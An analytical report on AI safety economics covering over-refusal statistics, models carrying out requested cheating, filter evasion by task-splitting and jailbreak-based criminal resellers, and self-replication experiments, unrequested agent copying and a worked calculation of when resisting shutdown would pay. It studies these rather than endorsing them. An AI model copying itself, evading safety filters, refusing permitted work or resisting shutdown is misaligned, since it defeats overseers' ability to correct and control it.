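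Models now vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and found refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.7 percent. These rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Airavata, which refused the most harmless prompts, still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones. A sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but the extremes show that a model can refuse a great deal and be little safer for it.

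The best commercial models make very few such mistakes on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives these rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages:

| Model | Refused, without a system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
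| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Over-refusal has clearly fallen, though the tests differ too much to say that it fell from 74 percent to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely.

The two columns for Fable 5.1 also show how extra caution increases mistaken refusals. The safety instructions on claude.ai raised the share of harmful requests that it handled harmlessly from 94.7 to 99.5 percent. They led to about 49 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and 3 more mistaken refusals per 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If these harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one, the added refusals outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The instructions can still be worthwhile if a harmful answer does much more damage than a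 refusal.

Progress is uneven, though. In tests of coding agents on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Sun and colleagues found the same problem in the 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning scores had barely changed. It refused 48 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 5 percent before safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22 percent, while the model's average safety score fell from 99 to 96 percent. Mathematics and coding scores alone would not have shown most of the lost usefulness.

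Anthropic's near-zero rates also exclude harmless requests caught by its production filters, because the company measured the rates with those filters switched off. Anthropic says that Fable 5's filters sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Even if only a tenth of those triggers were mistakes, the filters would wrongly interrupt up to one session in 200. A user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, which is much better than a refusal, but the answer comes from an older model.

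### Harmful requests refused as intended

An experiment on cheating gives some idea of the demand lost to refusals. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reporting earns about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six earns 60.

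When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they delegated the reports to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 percent stayed honest when they specified what to report for each roll, and about half did when they picked example data for the machine to learn from. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 84 to 88 percent asked for at least some cheating. Those who wrote instructions in plain language asked for cheating about 25 percent of the time, and about 15 percent asked for as much cheating as possible.

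In the experiment, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. In a second game, where people could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the four models complied about 60 percent of the time. Human agents complied with 25 to 40 percent of such requests across the two games, even though they lost money by refusing.

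These figures suggest that a model that refused to cheat could lose up to 15 percent of its users in a market like the die game, or up to 25 percent if it also refused to cheat a little. Real losses should be much smaller, because most work offers no such easy chance to cheat and the game had no audits. A one-in-four chance of a $1 fine would have cancelled the 25-cent gain. Some people would also accept an honest agent if they couldn't get a dishonest one, as employers often have to accept honest workers.

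But the dial results suggest that explicit requests understate the demand for cheating. A user who says only "maximise profit" has asked for nothing that a model would normally refuse, and may still be pleased if it cheats. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents based on the agents' past reports and preferred the dishonest ones. In Frank's theory, a visible conscience attracts partners who are afraid of being cheated, but in this study it put clients off because they would have shared in the proceeds of cheating.

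The models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask for help with fraud. Köbis and colleagues also found that cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, and fell less with general reminders about fairness. An operator can therefore make an agent more honest with little effort, as long as they know in advance how it will cheat.

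### Expensive checks on a few dangerous tasks

Safety measures also use computing power, and a company that ran expensive checks on every action would lose to one that didn't. It can avoid most of that expense by checking only dangerous actions. If a fraction *f* of actions uses *k* times the usual computing power, the total rises by a fraction *f*(*k* − 1). If 0.1 percent of actions use 100 times the usual amount, the total rises by 0.001 × 99, or about 10 percent. If every action did, it would rise by 9,900 percent.

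This works only if the company can tell which actions are dangerous. Suppose 0.1 percent of them are and a filter catches every one, but it also flags some harmless actions:

| Harmless actions flagged by mistake | Actions that get the expensive check | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 109% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 504% |

If a filter wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred, the scheme becomes eleven times as expensive. One remedy is to filter in stages. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, and sends only what the probe flags to a separate language model to check. If the probe flagged 5 percent of actions and each check cost half as much as the action, the second stage would add 2.5 percent to the cost of the actions.

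Filters are good at recognising dangerous subjects but worse at telling attackers from everyone else who works on them. Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's cybersecurity test. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis saw it hand over about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms by letting Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. The filters continue to block searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Whether someone has the source code is only a rough guide to intent, and Anthropic admits that the filters still block some harmless work. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5.1 performs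 almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so customers in that field gain almost nothing from the newer model unless they qualify for special access.

An attacker can also divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known attacks on software. The filters blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers asked only for permitted pieces, such as bug fixes and small utilities, without revealing what they were for. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, the filters' misses did little harm.

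Refusals suit this concentrated checking because the danger is often visible in the user's request. An agent's own misconduct is harder to narrow down to a few subjects. A filter for cyberattacks would not be expected to flag Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". If monitoring an action used a tenth as much computing as the action itself, monitoring every action would add 10 percent. That is about the same as checking one action in a thousand with a hundred times the computing the action used.

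## The market for uncensored and criminal-purpose models

If refusals drive away many customers, those customers should turn up at suppliers that refuse less. *Uncensored models* are language models that were never trained to refuse requests, or that someone has modified to stop refusing. Many are free versions of ordinary open models, which anyone can modify because the developer has published the weights. *Criminal-purpose models* are AI services sold to criminals as tools for fraud or hacking. These models' share of the market varies widely depending on whether one counts downloads, tokens, users or money.

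### Downloads

In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown searched Hugging Face for models whose names contain any of five words that advertise a lack of refusals, such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* reports 6,644 distinct models in 15,865 uploads, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many were still available in November, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

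Those uploads were about 0.5 percent of the 2.96 million public model repositories that The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports for the platform. About 86 percent of models there have had fewer than 200 downloads ever. The refusal-stripped models averaged about 3,300 downloads in a month, though a few popular ones probably account for most of those downloads.

Refusal-stripped models' share of downloads depends on the comparison. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the main open language models and counted 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026, and 71.2 million for the next eight major developers combined. The 22 million downloads of refusal-stripped models equal about a tenth of that total. The ratio was probably lower by July, because downloads of open models had been growing quickly. The share of all Hugging Face downloads is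 much smaller. One small embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, averaged about 221 million downloads a month in 2026, ten times as many as all the refusal-stripped models together.

But a download is only a request for a model's files. Automated systems repeatedly download the same small models to test software, and few of these tests need an uncensored one. The uncensored share could therefore be higher than a tenth among people who chat with open models.

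The labels aren't reliable, because publishers choose them and ThreatDown didn't test the models. For example, Stokel-Walker reports that the publisher of one version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, advertises it as stripped of refusals but says it still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. ThreatDown also left out models labelled only "nsfw" because ordinary adult-content models use that label too, so its count may miss many models that people use for erotic fiction.

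### Tokens, users and revenue

Tokens would measure use better than downloads do, but nobody seems to have published a token count for refusal-stripped models. The nearest data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand's monthly figures cover its ten most-used open models. In January 2026, 58 percent of the tokens in these figures went to models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which are ordinary developers. An uncensored model outside the top ten would not appear.

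For *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied about 100 trillion tokens of model use. Role-play made up roughly half of the tokens on open models. Most of it was games and storytelling, and a smaller part was adult content. This may well be the largest demand that strict models turn away, and nearly all of it is legal. Much of it seems to go to ordinary open models, so the people who want it often don't need an uncensored one.

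More than a billion people use AI. If each of the 22 million downloads came from a different person, refusal-stripped models would reach about 2 percent of AI users. The real share is probably lower, because people often download several versions of a model or download it again for another computer. But that month's count also leaves out people who downloaded a model earlier and still use it.

The criminal services are tiny by comparison. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* calls Kriminal one of the newest and most popular, and reports that it claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. That is one user for every 430,000 people who use AI, and an average of eight messages per user.

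Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If every Kriminal user bought its most expensive plan, at $99 a month, the service would take in $2.7 million a year. About 370 services of that size would together earn 1 percent of the two companies' revenue. Kriminal's true revenue is probably far lower, since 18,400 messages at its basic price of 10 cents each would have brought in $1,840.

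Free models earn no revenue but can still take paying customers from a developer, so revenue is a poor measure of their competitive effect. The table shows the revenue mainstream developers would have lost if everyone who downloaded a refusal-stripped model that month would otherwise have paid $20 a month for a mainstream subscription.

| Downloads per person in the month | People | Share of a billion AI users | Revenue lost per year | Compared with $100 billion |
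|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 million | 0.2% | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.3 million | 0.7% | $1.8 billion | 1.8% |
| 1 | 22 million | 2.2% | $5.3 billion | 5.3% |

Even the figure in the first row may be too high, because many people run open models for privacy or because they are free, and would not have bought a subscription however few requests it refused. The table leaves out business customers, who spend much more than $20 a month, but a large company is unlikely to move its work to a model labeled "uncensored".

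### What the criminal services sell

WormGPT was an early and widely reported example. It appeared in June 2023, and one of its creators closed it that August, according to 10alert. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes sellers using the WormGPT name in 2025 for tools built on two mainstream models, one of them xAI's Grok.

Newer services look more like ordinary software businesses. MessiahGPT offers 50 free queries and then charges from $8 a month, according to Paubox. Its sellers promise ransomware and phishing kits, according to research by the security company Trellix (reported in Ticong, 2026, *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). The sellers of Luciferus, another subscription service, present it as an alternative to tricking ChatGPT or Claude into helping (Markovic, September 2026,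 *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). DIG AI, an uncensored tool on the dark web, has been known since 2025 (Underhill, 2026, *DIG AI*). Kriminal has a free tier and paid plans from $12.99 a month.

*Dark AI* (2026), a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of more than 7,400 posts on underground sites, found prices for these models ranging from nothing to $990 a month. Prices depend on features, and BI.ZONE considers them comparable to those of public models. So criminals don't seem to pay a large premium for the lack of refusals, which they probably would if it were scarce and valuable.

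The number of sellers is growing. In *Теневой профит*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Белый (2026) reports that ready-made AI services had reached 34 percent of offers on hacker forums by November 2026. But advertisements are cheap to post, and counting them doesn't show how many people bought something.

The best customer figures come from the leaked source code of one service, which Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, and ITMO University examined. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. If 5 percent of Kriminal's users also pay, all on the $99 plan, Kriminal earns about $137,000 a year.

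### Where the ability comes from

The leaked service was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act like an AI without limits. It paraphrased public articles about computer security. The advertised automatic scanning and shape-changing viruses did not exist. Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that experts think buyers in the wider market are overpaying for ordinary, safe models.

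ThreatDown found in the code of Kriminal's website that Grok answers most of the requests and that models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta handle some of the rest. Kriminal supplies the website, the checkout and an instruction to the models to ignore their rules. Its owners, however, told customers that it was not a jailbreak of somebody else's model, meaning a way of getting the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. BI.ZONE estimates that about 30 percent of the uncensored models on offer are public models with preset instructions like Kriminal's, and that the other 70 percent are open models with extra training on malicious material.

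Nearly all the capability in this market therefore comes from mainstream developers, most of which train their models to refuse. Hendrycks argues that agents with looser rules outcompete and replace stricter ones. These services can't replace mainstream developers, because they depend on them for better models. A service like Kriminal can be as capable as the model it resells, but only until the developer closes its account. A service that runs an open model can't lose access this way, but it has to wait for somebody to publish a better one. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open models take 5 to 13 months to match closed ones on hacking tasks.

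A reseller that pays its bills passes part of its revenue to the developer whose rules it is breaking, so the developer still earns income from some of the demand that refusals are meant to turn away. The sum is trivial for 18,400 messages, but it makes the developer's loss from refusing even smaller.

Other sellers don't pay at all. Google's researchers found stolen access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6, less than MessiahGPT's cheapest plan. Some sellers promise to replace an account if the developer bans it, which suggests that bans are common enough to worry customers. Supply also looks ample. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes one batch of data, stolen from 5,871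 infected computers, that contained thousands of working logins for technology and AI companies.

### Use that leaves no record

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. Hugging Face download counts don't show the full extent of use either, because one downloaded copy can serve a whole office or criminal gang for years. The counts also miss models that people get from other platforms and models whose refusals a company removes itself and never uploads.

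That is a serious gap for estimating harm, because a single copy is enough to commit a crime. It matters less for estimating how many customers refusals drive away. If large numbers of people were leaving mainstream models for private uncensored ones, the loss would eventually show up in sales. According to Todd, professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. They might have earned more with fewer refusals, but there is no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers.

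### Why the share is small

People may have little use for the help that models refuse to give. Downloads of open models offer a rough test, because the ordinary version and the version with refusals removed are both free and, if the removal was done well, about equally capable. Someone who wanted fewer refusals would lose almost nothing by choosing the modified version, yet the official releases get about ten times as many downloads. Automated downloads inflate that ratio, and some ordinary open models may refuse so little that there is no reason to modify them. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain if most users found refusals a serious nuisance.

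The weakness of open models better explains why some people stay with closed ones. A programmer choosing between the best model available and one that is 5 to 13 months behind will probably take the best one, even if it sometimes refuses requests. Criminals have less need for the best model. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that they mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, and an older model can do that well.

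Uncensored models were too weak to help much with more demanding attacks, at least until recently. BI.ZONE reported in June 2026 that none of the popular ones it tested could produce a ready-to-use tool, and the worst scripts didn't run at all. Experts could use the models to save time, but beginners got little from them. By September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

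Bans on hosting and payment seem to explain fairly little. Hugging Face forbids models designed to generate malicious code, and in October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models from the same publisher and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Kriminal runs on mainstream cloud services and takes cryptocurrency. Each supplier sees only one part of the business, so none can easily tell what the whole is for. Stricter bans might shrink the paid services, but free models don't depend on payment companies.

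Distrust probably does more to keep the paid services small. Many of them are scams or disguised access to ordinary models, and some promise anonymity while recording everything, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Buyers who are cheated can't easily report it to the police.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how a market can be ruined when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a working criminal tool is worth $90 a month to a buyer and a fake is worth nothing. If buyers think that only one seller in three is genuine, they will pay at most $30. A genuine seller whose costs are $40 a month per customer has to close, while a fraud who passes off a free model as their own can stay in business. Buyers then have even more reason to distrust sellers. Free trials, such as MessiahGPT's 50 queries, may be an attempt to get around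 this problem.

Criminals who don't trust these services can try to get a mainstream model to help instead. More than 77 percent of the posts BI.ZONE studied were about getting around the limits of public models, and 22 percent were about uncensored ones. The code people got this way usually contained errors, although experts could piece together something that worked. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found that refusals did little to stop the attackers it studied. One attacker gave up on a model that refused and completed the task with an uncensored version.

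The number of posts doesn't measure purchases, and people may write more about jailbreaks because jailbreaks stop working and need replacing. Still, jailbreaks and stolen accounts together seem to best explain why criminals buy so few special models. They don't explain why the general public doesn't use uncensored models, since most people never try a jailbreak. Low demand and the better quality of mainstream products are more likely reasons.

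Customers who dislike refusals can also choose a mainstream product that refuses less than others. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer questions that most other AI systems reject. Grok still has rules, which is why Kriminal has to instruct it to ignore them. Grok's popularity doesn't show how much customers value looser rules, because Grok also differs from its rivals in price, ability and its connection to the social network X.

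### If refusals worked better

Because users can get around refusals, refusing requests appears to cost developers less than it would if refusals always worked. A developer that stopped every jailbreak would lose the customers who now rely on jailbreaks. If those customers accounted for 0.1% of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together would lose $100 million a year. A competitor's price cut could easily cost them more.

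Security professionals may be more valuable customers to lose, since they have legal reasons to ask for the same things as criminals. The start-up Abliteration openly sells a version of GLM-5.3, with most of its refusals removed, for testing computer defences and AI agents. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), it is aimed at developers who find models such as Claude Fable 5 too cautious. Abliteration has kept the refusals for sexual material involving children and text about self-harm.

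Hugging Face had the same problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attackers' code with leading closed models, but the models refused. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an ordinary open model, on their own computers.

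## What agents lose by not copying themselves and by accepting shutdown

When customers want more work from a model, its developer starts more copies and pays for the computers with the customers' money. A ban on self-replication therefore rules out only unauthorised copies. How much the model loses depends on how long those copies would last and how much computing power they would add to what customers already pay for.

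### Copying against removal

Unauthorised copies disappear when somebody finds them. If each copy produces new ones at a rate of *b* a day and people remove copies at a rate of *r* a day, a population that starts with *N*₀ copies has

*N* = *N*₀ e^((*b* − *r*)*t*)

copies after *t* days. The net growth rate is *b* − *r*, and the population shrinks if this is negative.

Zhou and Freeman work on the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they expect models that spread across cheap internet-connected devices to have a doubling time of days. A doubling time of five days would make *b* equal to ln 2 ÷ 5, or 13.9 percent a day. The table starts with 1,000 copies and assumes there are always more devices to infect.

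| Removed per day | Net growth per day | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9% | 4.1 million |
| 5% | 8.9% | 204,000 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10,200 |
| 15% | −1.1% | 505 |
| 20% | −6.1% | 25 |

The population of copies grows if the average copy survives more than about seven days. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for two months. If copies lasted that long on average, their number would double every 5.7 days, almost as fast as if nobody were looking for them.

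### Tests of copying

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an agent would need to do to replicate by itself, such as obtaining resources and keeping a copy running. The models succeeded at many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

A year later, agents could complete the whole process of copying themselves, at least against easy targets. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and started working copies of a model there. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in one year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

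Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 81 percent by copying Qwen, an open model, rather than itself. When a smaller Qwen model did the copying, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. At that rate, the number of copies shrinks unless the average copy gets more than three attempts before somebody removes it. A copy took about 50 minutes, so three attempts might take two and a half hours if each copy could find three more computers as poorly secured as the ones in the test. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI getting out of control.

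Zhou and Freeman tested copying across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Of the open models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed the process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on cheap hardware, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026.

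The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits of this result, most of which Zhou and Freeman state themselves. The simulated devices required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound. They were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, which ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the programs and told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Kurtzer is right that the test doesn't show a model replicating by itself on household devices. But the missing pieces are mostly skill and hardware, and both have been improving quickly.

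### Copies nobody asked for

An agent that can copy itself when told to may never do so otherwise. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, each managing an online service on a cluster of computers, with instructions that did not mention copying. In one task, the service was overloaded and needed two extra copies of the agent. In the other, an automatic process was removing copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. The table gives the share of trials in which a model made more copies than the task required.

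| Model | Overloaded service | Service losing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models have a marked tendency towards uncontrolled copying under pressure. The second task is weak evidence that the agents wish to survive, though, because they were told to keep the service running, and making spare copies is one way to do that. Each model also had only ten trials per task.

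The first task is more useful for judging what an agent loses through restraint. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B both fixed the overload every time, but Claude made two new copies per trial and Qwen an average of 6.6. If a copy costs its operator $2.50 an hour to run, Qwen's 4.6 extra copies waste $11.50 an hour. Qwen does better if success is measured by the number of copies, but the extra expense gives its operator a reason to switch to Claude.

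Telling the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from copying and reduced o4-mini's copying from nine trials to two. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, though never more than the service needed. Adding a threat to shut down any agent that failed raised o4-mini's count from two to three. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as survival pressure overriding a rule, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

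### How much computing power the copies would have

Zhou and Freeman's team bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single copy of the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take about 13 minutes. At 50 cents per million tokens, the 15 boxes would earn less than two cents a day.

Hijacking millions of devices provides less computing power than one might expect. Kimwolf was a network of more than two million hacked devices, mostly TV boxes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, all 40 would cost about $876,000 a year, and one customer paying $22,000 a year could fund as much computing as 50,000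 hacked devices provide.

If OpenAI and Anthropic spent half of their combined $100 billion in annualised revenue on computing at the same price, they could pay for about 2.3 million H100s. To match that computing power, a model would need to hijack about 14 TV boxes for every person on Earth. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would lose more if one in a thousand customers left than it could gain from free use of the Kimwolf botnet.

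A model that nobody pays for has less to lose, but it may also have a legal way to spread. At 15 boxes per copy, a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies. Alibaba's open Qwen models had more than a thousand times that many downloads in February 2026 alone, although many never became running copies.

Better computers would change the comparison. Zhou and Freeman call the chips in data centres a clear, high-value target for a program of this kind. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers from the University of Toronto and several other institutions have built a prototype computer virus that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the machines it infects. A single hacked H100 would be worth 50,000 TV boxes, but its owner is far more likely to notice that it has slowed down.

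An agent could also steal money and rent computers with it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people (*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, 2024). METR first thought that such agents would struggle to earn enough money or to obtain chips without a legal identity, but changed its mind on both points after researching them. For example, agents that captured 5 percent of the market for business email scams would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

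At $2.50 an hour, $300 million would rent about 13,700 H100s for a year, more than 300 times Kimwolf's computing power. A criminal organisation with that much computing power would be serious, but it would have only 0.6 percent of what customers pay for in the example above. The 5 percent is also an assumption about how well the agents would do against existing criminals and the police. An agent that could achieve it would lose a lot of income by following rules against fraud and unauthorised copying, and could replace that income by working for customers only if it was good enough to win them.

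The third possibility is to hide inside the companies that own the best computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed this risk with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, the assessment concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Such a group would need about 40 of the 2.3 million chips to match a network of two million TV boxes. But the chips' owner can turn them off, and the paid copies run on them too, so discovery could lead the developer to withdraw the whole model.

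### Getting rid of the copies

Copies on household devices would be harder to remove, because no central switch can turn them off. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer achieves little once the agent has working copies elsewhere. The Decoder describes a shutdown across national borders as a "jurisdictional nightmare". AISI warned in 2025 that the harm from replicating agents might be especially hard to reverse.

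Defenders have some advantages too. A model is a very large file, and TV boxes in different homes don't normally send each other large files. Stanciuc says internet providers could look for such transfers and quarantine the customers involved. Busy copies are also easier to notice than idle ones, so staying hidden limits how useful they can be.

Growth would slow as well once the vulnerable devices began to run out. Suppose there is room for *K* copies, and a device that someone has cleaned can be infected again. The copying rate then falls to *b*(1 − *N*/*K*), and the population settles at

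*N** = *K*(1 − *r*/*b*).

If there is room for 133,000 copies and their doubling time is five days, removing 10 percent a day would leave a permanent population of about 37,000, and removing 5 percent a day would leave 85,000. If nobody removed any copies, a population starting from a single copy would fill most of the room within about three months.

Removing 15 percent of the copies a day would eventually wipe them out, but going from 37,000 to the last one would take more than two years. At 20 percent, it would take about five months. Permanently fixing the devices would work faster because it also reduces *K*. But the makers of cheap TV boxes have little reason to fix them, and many owners would never know they had a problem.

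A population like this could therefore last a long time and do a lot of damage while earning almost nothing. Its fitness would be high if measured in copies rather than money. Unauthorised copying on cheap devices is dangerous mainly because it is hard to undo, and much less because it would help a model beat its commercial rivals.

### Accepting shutdown

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that models have got around attempts to switch them off in some tests. Those models had no customers to lose, so the tests can't show whether resisting shutdown would help an agent compete.

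Most shutdowns are routine. A company hires an agent for a project, the project ends, and the company shuts the agent down. If the agent refuses to stop, the company keeps paying for a computer that does nothing useful, which at $2.50 an hour comes to $60 a day. The company will probably hire a different agent next time.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 10,000 copies working for customers, and an operator decides to stop one of them. Resisting the shutdown works half the time. The attempt has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, and if it does, worried customers cancel the contracts that pay for 5 percent of the copies.

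For the model as a whole, resistance saves half a copy on average and loses 0.1 × 500 = 50 copies. It would benefit the model only if the chance of publicity were below 0.1 percent, and the true threshold is lower still because the copy saved has no customer. The one running copy has a different incentive, because it is certain to stop if it complies and has an even chance of continuing if it resists, while nearly all the cancelled contracts belong to other copies.

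Competition will not usually reward a copy for resisting shutdown in its own interest. All 10,000 copies have the same weights, so if one tends to resist, the others probably do too. If operators stop each copy once a month, that makes 10,000 attempts to resist every month. Even if only one in a thousand became public, there would be ten scandals a month.

The calculation changes when the developer retires the whole model, because its contracts are ending anyway and it has none left to put at risk. If an attempt to escape has a 1 percent chance of leaving 1,000 unauthorised copies running somewhere, the average gain is 10 copies. But if the model's customers are moving to a successor from the same developer, a scandal would still lose the successor an average of 50 copies.

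| What the developer shuts down | Copies that count | Average gain from resisting | Average loss from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | That copy alone | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| One copy | All copies of the model | 0.5 | 50 |
| The whole model | That model alone | 10 | 0 |
| The whole model | The model and its successor | 10 | 50 |

A successor counts toward the old model's copies only to the extent that it resembles the old model. If a developer builds each model from the last one's code, data and character, the models form something like a family line, and accepting retirement helps that line. If the successor is a completely new design, or the developer goes bankrupt and has no successor to offer, a model that accepts retirement gives up its last chance of more copies.

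The chances and losses in this example are invented, because there is no public record of how many customers leave after an agent resists shutdown. But the losses would have to be much smaller to reverse the result in the second row. If 0.05 percent of contracts were at stake instead of 5 percent, the average loss would be half a copy, equal to the gain. Contracts also matter less to an agent strong enough to take the computers it needs by force.

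### The return of GPT-4o

Users' objections can reverse a model's retirement even if the model doesn't resist. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the list of models in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to its warm manner and complained, and some described its disappearance as the loss of a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. It could do this so quickly because it still had the weights, so shutdown need not be final for a model whose weights are kept.

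The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company removed the model.

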